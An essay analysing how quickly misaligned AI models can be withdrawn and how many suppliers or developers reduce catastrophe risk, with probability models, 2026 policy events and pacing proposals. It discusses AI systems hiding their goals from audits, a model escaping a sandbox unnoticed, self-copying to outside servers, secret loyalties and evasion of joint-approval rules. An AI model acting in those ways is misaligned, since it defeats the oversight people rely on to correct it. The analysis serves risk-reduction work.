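Nobody can repeat the June switch-off with an open-weight model. Users run it on their own machines or on rented servers, out of reach of developers and governments, as Fortune (2026) observed during the suspension. The developer can stop offering the files and publish a corrected version, and hosting sites can take the old one down, but people who already have a copy can keep using it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions partly because there is no practical way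 to contain them after publication.

For a single customer, though, open weights can make withdrawal easier. A bank that runs a model on its own servers can turn it off at any time without asking the developer, so the bank's own w could be very high. It can also keep the model if the developer goes bankrupt or a government cuts off supply, which is why some companies want an open-weight model as a backup.

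Withdrawing a system in time is harder when a single misaligned copy anywhere could harm everyone. Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same open-weight model, and each independently has a 99% chance of removing it in time once the fault becomes known. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Some would fail because they hadn't heard about the fault or didn't believe the report. For a harm that one copy could cause alone, w is therefore close to zero, however careful most users are.

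Even organisations that want to remove such models may find it slow. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were widely adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing them later would take years. Both had political reasons to stress the danger, and their main concern was China, not misalignment. But the Pentagon needed seven months to remove a model from one department, even with a presidential order and a known list of contractors, so it is plausible that removing models from a whole economy would take years.

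A hosted model can become hard to withdraw, like an open-weight one, if someone steals its files or if, as some researchers fear, the system copies itself to outside servers. The supplier could then switch off every copy it knows about and still leave one running. A hosted model's high w therefore depends on its supplier keeping the files secure.

### Who can order a withdrawal

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

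Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system only stops it from being supplied further, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. Ending all use of a misaligned system would therefore require a recall. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a system might stay in use elsewhere and do its damage from there. The Commission does not seem to have used this power yet, and it may hold talks with the developer first, which could delay urgent action.

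The United States has no comparable federal law and has been using older powers instead. The government did not publish the June order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as the June order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

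No court had settled the question by the time the controls ended, because Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, mentions one customer challenge, by a legal technology company that sued after its Canadian staff lost access. The law firm also notes that an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release, but expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

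An export control is also an odd tool for removing a dangerous system, because it restricts foreigners and leaves domestic use alone. The June order shut the system down completely only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship. If it can check nationality next time, it could obey an identical order and keep the model running for every American. The system would then stay in use in the country where most of its important customers probably are.

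The supply-chain designation is narrower still, since it covers work for the military, and court rulings on it have been mixed. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked the measures before her but confirmed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The government had used two separate laws, and a month later Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a ruling in the government's favour.

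In the United States, the person with the clearest authority to withdraw a misaligned model is the head of the company that makes it, who also stands to lose the most money by doing so. Anthropic said in a June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. If Congress passed such a law, officials could act on a misalignment problem without first finding a misuse or export problem.

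### What the record implies for w

The earlier formula w = e^(−hL) converts these delays into the chance that no catastrophe happens before the withdrawal is complete, where L is the length of the withdrawal in months and h is the monthly rate of catastrophe. The table assumes that someone has already decided to withdraw the system. The three-month figure for a company is an assumption based on a former Hugging Face manager's remark to Chen and Soni that moving a company's AI systems usually takes several months.

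| Withdrawal | Time taken | w if h = 20% a month | w if h = 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from ultimatum to switch-off | 9 hours | 0.998 | over 0.999 |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, from decision to end of rollback | about 2 days | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| A company moving its work to another model | 3 months | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| The Pentagon's phase-out | 220 days | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Every copy of an open-weight model | never | 0 | 0 |

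The 0.3 in the worked example looks about right for a sole supplier whose systems a customer has built into important work, if danger develops quickly. The 0.95 is harder to support because it requires the whole move to take about eight days. The only withdrawals that fast happened when a supplier switched off its own model. No large organisation in these cases moved established work to another supplier nearly that quickly.

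A slower move could still be worthwhile. If leaving a sole supplier takes as long as it took the Pentagon and h is 20%, a second supplier lowers the risk only if it shortens the move to about two and a half months, even if customers identify every misaligned system. If they identify 75% of them, the move must take less than six weeks. Customers who have never practised using their second contract may well exceed both limits.

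### How a second supplier helps, and what happens to the others

Having a second supplier makes little difference to the switch-off itself. Fable 5 was shut off in the same nine hours for customers with five other suppliers and for customers with none. If suppliers always turned off a misaligned model at once, w would be close to 1 with or without a second supplier.

Having several suppliers helps in two other ways. Customers can leave without waiting for the supplier or a government to act, which matters when the supplier denies that anything is wrong. A government may also be more willing to order a shutdown if it knows that hospitals and power companies can carry on. Officials had an easy choice in June because little depended on Fable 5. If a model were widely used and had no substitutes, they would have to weigh the certain, immediate harm of switching it off against the disputed harm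 of leaving it on.

For this to work, Forrester says customers should build their software so that they can send work to a different supplier, test the alternative before they need it, and keep a record of every process that depends on a particular model. They should also ask which models are inside the products they buy, because a company that has dropped a supplier may still be using its model through someone else's software. Most of this takes months to set up, so signing a second contract does not by itself give a customer much of a substitute.

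When one supplier is withdrawn, the others have to take over its work. Suppose three suppliers each do a third of a country's AI work, and the government withdraws one for a reason unrelated to misalignment, as in June. The other two then do half each. With the danger function used earlier, at η = 2 and a 10% chance that each lineage is misaligned, the risk rises from 4.0% to 5.5%. A second withdrawal would raise it to 10%. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause the harm, the same two withdrawals would lower the risk from 27.1% to 19% and then to 10%, provided the remaining systems gain no new powers to do harm.

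When one system is withdrawn, the remaining systems would probably gain some of its access. A model that had been summarising routine documents might take over an intelligence database or a payment system, which could let it do irreparable damage on its own. The customer would be granting that access in a hurry, when there is least time for an audit. If the first system was withdrawn for misalignment, the customer would also have more reason to suspect the others, since they may share the flaw that caused it.

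The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which illustrates how customers choose in these circumstances. In September, Michael said that Maven users preferred the new versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Those are good reasons to prefer a product, but they aren't evidence about its goals. Earlier in the year, models from two of the three replacement suppliers had broken into real organisations' systems. If the Pentagon had dropped Claude because it was misaligned, it would have had no better evidence that the replacements were sound. Forrester makes a similar point about companies that switched to foreign models after June, arguing that this only "relocates risk".

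A customer can avoid some of this by auditing the substitute in advance, at least as strictly as it audited the current system, and by limiting what the substitute can access when it takes over. Nobody will have time to do either during a withdrawal. Even with both measures, the customer will rely more heavily on fewer systems, and nobody has verified the goals of any of them.

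## Choosing the number of suppliers when goals cannot be verified

No developer can yet verify a system's goals, so customers and governments have to decide how many suppliers to rely on without knowing which, if any, have produced a misaligned system. The right number depends partly on who is choosing, because a company, a government and a group of states control different things.

### Who is choosing

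Suppose customers around the world use five lineages, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 41%. If a company drops one of its two suppliers, all five lineages are still in use elsewhere, so the risk stays at 41%. If a government merges its country's three developers into one, three lineages remain in the world and the risk falls to 27%. Reducing the number to one, with a risk of 10%, would require an agreement among all states that have their own developers.

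The company still controls what its AI systems can reach. If it runs a power grid, a model without access to the grid's controls can't easily use them to do harm. The number of lineages that can reach the controls therefore matters much more than the number of contracts. The company could buy report-writing from five suppliers while giving only one of them access to the controls.

A government faces the same choice when it buys AI for itself, though the access it grants is usually more dangerous. It can also regulate developers, but only those within its reach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, a government that stopped its own developers for a year would probably see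 a foreign lineage replace them at the frontier.

### The options when hidden goals are hard to find

The table below reuses the worked example, in which one misaligned system is enough to cause harm, p is 10%, and the chance of timely withdrawal is 0.3 for a sole supplier and 0.95 where there is a substitute. Here d is 0.2, near the bottom of the range that the audit experiments support for systems that hide their goals.

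| Arrangement | Risk |
|---|---|
| Two suppliers in use | 15.5% |
| One supplier in use | 9.4% |
| One supplier, after 60 days of extra testing | 8.5% |
| One supplier in use and one spare | 8.3% |
| Two suppliers that must both approve any dangerous act, if the rule holds 80% of the time | 3.6% |
| Two suppliers in use, after a slowdown that raises d to 0.9 | 2.9% |

A customer can drop to one supplier without any new technology, but it then has no substitute if that supplier goes bankrupt, has an outage or is shut off by a government order, as Fable 5 was in June. A country could also cut the number of lineages by merging its developers. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) recount in *Against racing to AGI*. But the commission wanted to win a race, and a hurried project may well have a higher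 p.

Keeping a spare supplier works slightly better than relying on a sole supplier, but it requires a second contract, regular trials and staff who know both systems. It helps only with harm that would come through the customer's own access. The spare is usually another customer's main supplier, so if it releases a pathogen elsewhere, this customer suffers too.

Limits on what any one system may do work differently, because they can stop a single misaligned system from being enough. A customer could require two suppliers' systems to approve every dangerous act, much like the two-person rule at nuclear sites. The rule will sometimes fail, because staff bypass it or a system finds a way round it. If it fails with probability b, and nobody ever identifies a misaligned system, the risk is

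P(both misaligned) + b × P(exactly one misaligned)

If a customer instead picks one of the two suppliers at random and uses only that one, the risk is the same expression with b set to one half, because when exactly one supplier is misaligned, the customer has picked it half the time. Two suppliers are therefore safer than one if the rule holds more than half the time. This is true whatever p is and whatever flaws the suppliers share, unless they always go wrong together. Because d is zero here, this result is probably the best answer to the claim that several suppliers help only if someone can find the bad one.

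In practice, it may be difficult to make the rule hold more than half the time. In AISI's weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, and a rule that failed that often would barely be worth having. Joint approval also slows the work and blocks some sound requests. If each system refuses 2% of them, the pair refuses about 4%. These drawbacks are acceptable for opening a dam's gates but not for answering customers' emails.

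Staged release gives a new model harmless work, or none, until testers have had time to examine it. The benefit depends on how fast they find problems. In the earlier example with a fast-building danger, a d of 0.2 means that testers find a misaligned system at a rate of 5% a month. They would then catch about 2% of misaligned systems in 14 days, 9% in 60 days, 14% in 90 days and half in about 14 months. Testing of any length would miss a system that behaves perfectly until it strikes.

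Slowing development gives researchers more time to improve the tests. If they raised d from 0.2 to 0.9, a second supplier would become worthwhile. Nobody knows how long that would take, and several developers would have to slow down together.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On the same day, two leading developers published proposals for gaining time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI systems, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up.

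The inside evaluators are most directly relevant to d, because they would have nearly the same access as employees. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only teams to find the planted goal were those with deeper access than a customer has. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety work. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

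The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait applies only to that research, so by itself it wouldn't keep a model from customers.

Estimates of the time gained are small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

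Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed two principles for limiting AI capability, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary on OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as alignment and security improve. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

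A capability limit could keep every system too weak to cause a catastrophe alone, which would help even if d were zero. OpenAI's reason for a limit goes further, since Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model has access to, and a model under the limit might still do irreparable damage if someone connected it to a laboratory. Downes also objects that limits that keep changing are equivalent to having no limits.

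The effect of either proposal depends on how many developers follow it. Suppose that slowing down halves a developer's chance of producing a misaligned lineage, from 10% to 5%. The chance that at least one of five developers produces a misaligned lineage then falls from 41% to 38% if one slows down, and to 23% if all five do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

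Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They object that a race also raises the winner's risk of catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI. If this lowers the winner's payoff from 4 to below 3, a side that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. Each side's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and inspections could change that expectation.

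Critics also dispute who should set the pace and whether slowing is enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic is winning the race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near a precipice and thinks the driver should stop. He estimates that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85.

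### The case for several developers

The number of developers matters for reasons other than misalignment. Hadshar and Davidson, in the note that Scher answered with his urn argument, examined what would change if Western countries merged their AGI projects into one. Their main worry was that this would concentrate power, which could make it easier for a small group to seize power permanently. A single project would have more resources than any of several rivals, and no competitors with both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and would probably work more closely with the government.

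Someone inside a project might train its models to be secretly loyal to one person or faction. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to be easier to hide when fewer independent people have the skill to identify it, so a merger, which lowers N, could also lower d.

Competition also affects how careful developers are. It can cause a race to the bottom, in which they neglect safety to get ahead, or a race to the top, in which they examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and build safer products. Hadshar and Davidson expect safer products only to the extent that customers want them and can tell which products are safer. When d is low, customers can reward visible good behaviour, such as publishing audits, but not sound goals.

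Amodei describes a race to the top in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in it. This works best for a company in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate".

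Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect of merging is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think governments could regulate the worst of the racing between Western developers, and they expect China to speed up in response to a merger. They would reconsider if such regulation proved impossible, or if only a single project could protect its models from theft.

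They also put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, and this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose one misaligned system is enough to cause doom and nobody can identify it. If p is 1%, going from one project to three adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If p is 10%, it adds 17. Someone who thinks a single project would raise the chance of dictatorship by 5 points, and who considers both outcomes equally bad, should prefer three projects if p is 1% and one if p is 10%. The best number of developers can therefore depend on p, even though p hardly affected the break-even for a second supplier.

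Their note includes two arrangements that fall between a single project and a free market. In the first, several projects continue, but a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. In the second, a central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, and private companies adapt its models and sell them. Having many suppliers would protect customers from monopoly prices, but a flaw from the shared pretraining could reach every product.

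### Whether diverse systems can check each other

Other researchers want many systems because they think alignment can never be complete. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. In the paper's example, an AI agent simulates a program and settles into steady behaviour only if the program stops. A procedure that could always predict whether such agents would settle would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

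This rules out a method that works for every possible agent, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular agent, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop. A developer needs to verify only the systems it chooses to build. Verification is out of reach today because current methods are too weak.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose an "ecosystem" of AI systems with different goals, so that none dominates and each can resist the others' extremes. They state that the chance of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, if their objectives are unrelated. This is the p^N formula, which applies when harm requires every system to be misaligned. Adding systems does not protect against a harm that one could do alone, unless the others can stop it.

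Their experiment had AI models debate contentious questions, such as whether to protect nature even if that meant radically changing civilisation. One group contained commercial models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a human expert who tried to provoke them. The other contained open models, two of which had instructions to argue for subversive positions. The researchers measured changes in the tone, meaning and complexity of the comments.

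The commercial models' opinions hardly changed and formed at most 5 clusters, while the open models' opinions shifted more often and formed more than 12. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the open group as more resilient because it is less likely to settle on a single harmful opinion. The same summary reports that the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but would also be harder to correct if they were already wrong.

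The experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe, because the agents could only write comments and had no chance to do irreparable harm or to stop another agent from doing it. The two groups also differed in more than openness. One faced a single human provocateur and the other faced two AI agents, which the researchers think may explain part of the result. Two of the open models often agreed with the subversive agents, so a misaligned system might persuade its neighbours to join it as easily as they could restrain it.

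The proposal would be stronger if diverse systems also had to approve each other's dangerous acts, because each could then block an act without having to win an argument.

### One supervised project, or a halt

*An international project to develop AGI*, also published by Forethought, argues the opposite of Hadshar and Davidson's note. The project would follow Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would pay for it, and one or more companies would do the development under contract. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The main benefit is that a project without close rivals could stop for a few months at a critical moment.

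The plan divides control among several governments instead of using several model lineages. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted model files, so no government could easily take the models for itself. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

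Several switches on one lineage could raise w a great deal. If any founder could trigger a shutdown, and each had an independent 50% chance of acting on a true finding, the chance that at least one would act would be 99.8%. But if each also had a 2% chance per year of using its switch without good reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 17% per year. The proposal acknowledges that the United States might refuse such switches, and suggests that each country could instead control its own share of the chips.

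A single project would still depend on one lineage, with no other frontier lineage to compare it with. The person who proposed it lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power as the main worries, and has become more hesitant since writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) prefer a halt to dangerous AI development. Scher also made the urn argument, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development everywhere, and later to use it. Development would resume only when researchers had justified confidence that it was safe, which might take decades.

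They judge the risk of losing control to be low under a halt, medium if countries held each other back by threatening sabotage, and high under a US national project or light regulation. They also describe a halt as hard to carry out, slow to deliver AI's benefits and incomplete as a strategy. It would stop new systems from appearing, but governments would still have to decide what to do about those already in use.

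Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants a pause in AI research now, followed by an attempt at an international agreement. If that failed and China insisted on racing, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

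For someone who expects a catastrophe within a year, a 60-day wait is far too short, and a treaty may come too late. A unilateral pause can start sooner, but it leaves the other lineages running. This is a strong reason to build the means for a joint halt before anyone agrees one is needed. People who think a halt is unnecessary today could support that too.

### Matching the arrangement to the answers

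In the table below, w is the chance that a customer with only one supplier could drop it in time. Values of d above about 0.6 and of w above about 0.8 count as high. Where each lineage carries only a small risk, the advice to governments gives more weight to the danger of concentrated power.

| Is one misaligned system enough? | d | w | Customer | Government or group of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
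| Yes | High | High | One supplier in use | Several developers, with outside audits |
| Yes | High | Low | One in use and a tested spare, or two in use if a spare would not be ready | Legal power to order shutdowns, and no open weights for such models |
| Yes | Low | High | One in use, with long trials on harmless work and joint approval for irreversible acts | Licences for training more capable models |
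| Yes | Low | Low | No AI access to the dangerous controls, or strict joint approval | A joint slowdown or halt, or one supervised project |
| No | High | High | Several lineages, with a replacement ready for any that fails | Several independent developers |
| No | High | Low | Several lineages, each with too small a share to do the harm alone | Several independent developers, and regular practice in switching |
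| No | Low | Either | Several lineages from different training methods | Several independent developers, and tests for shared flaws |
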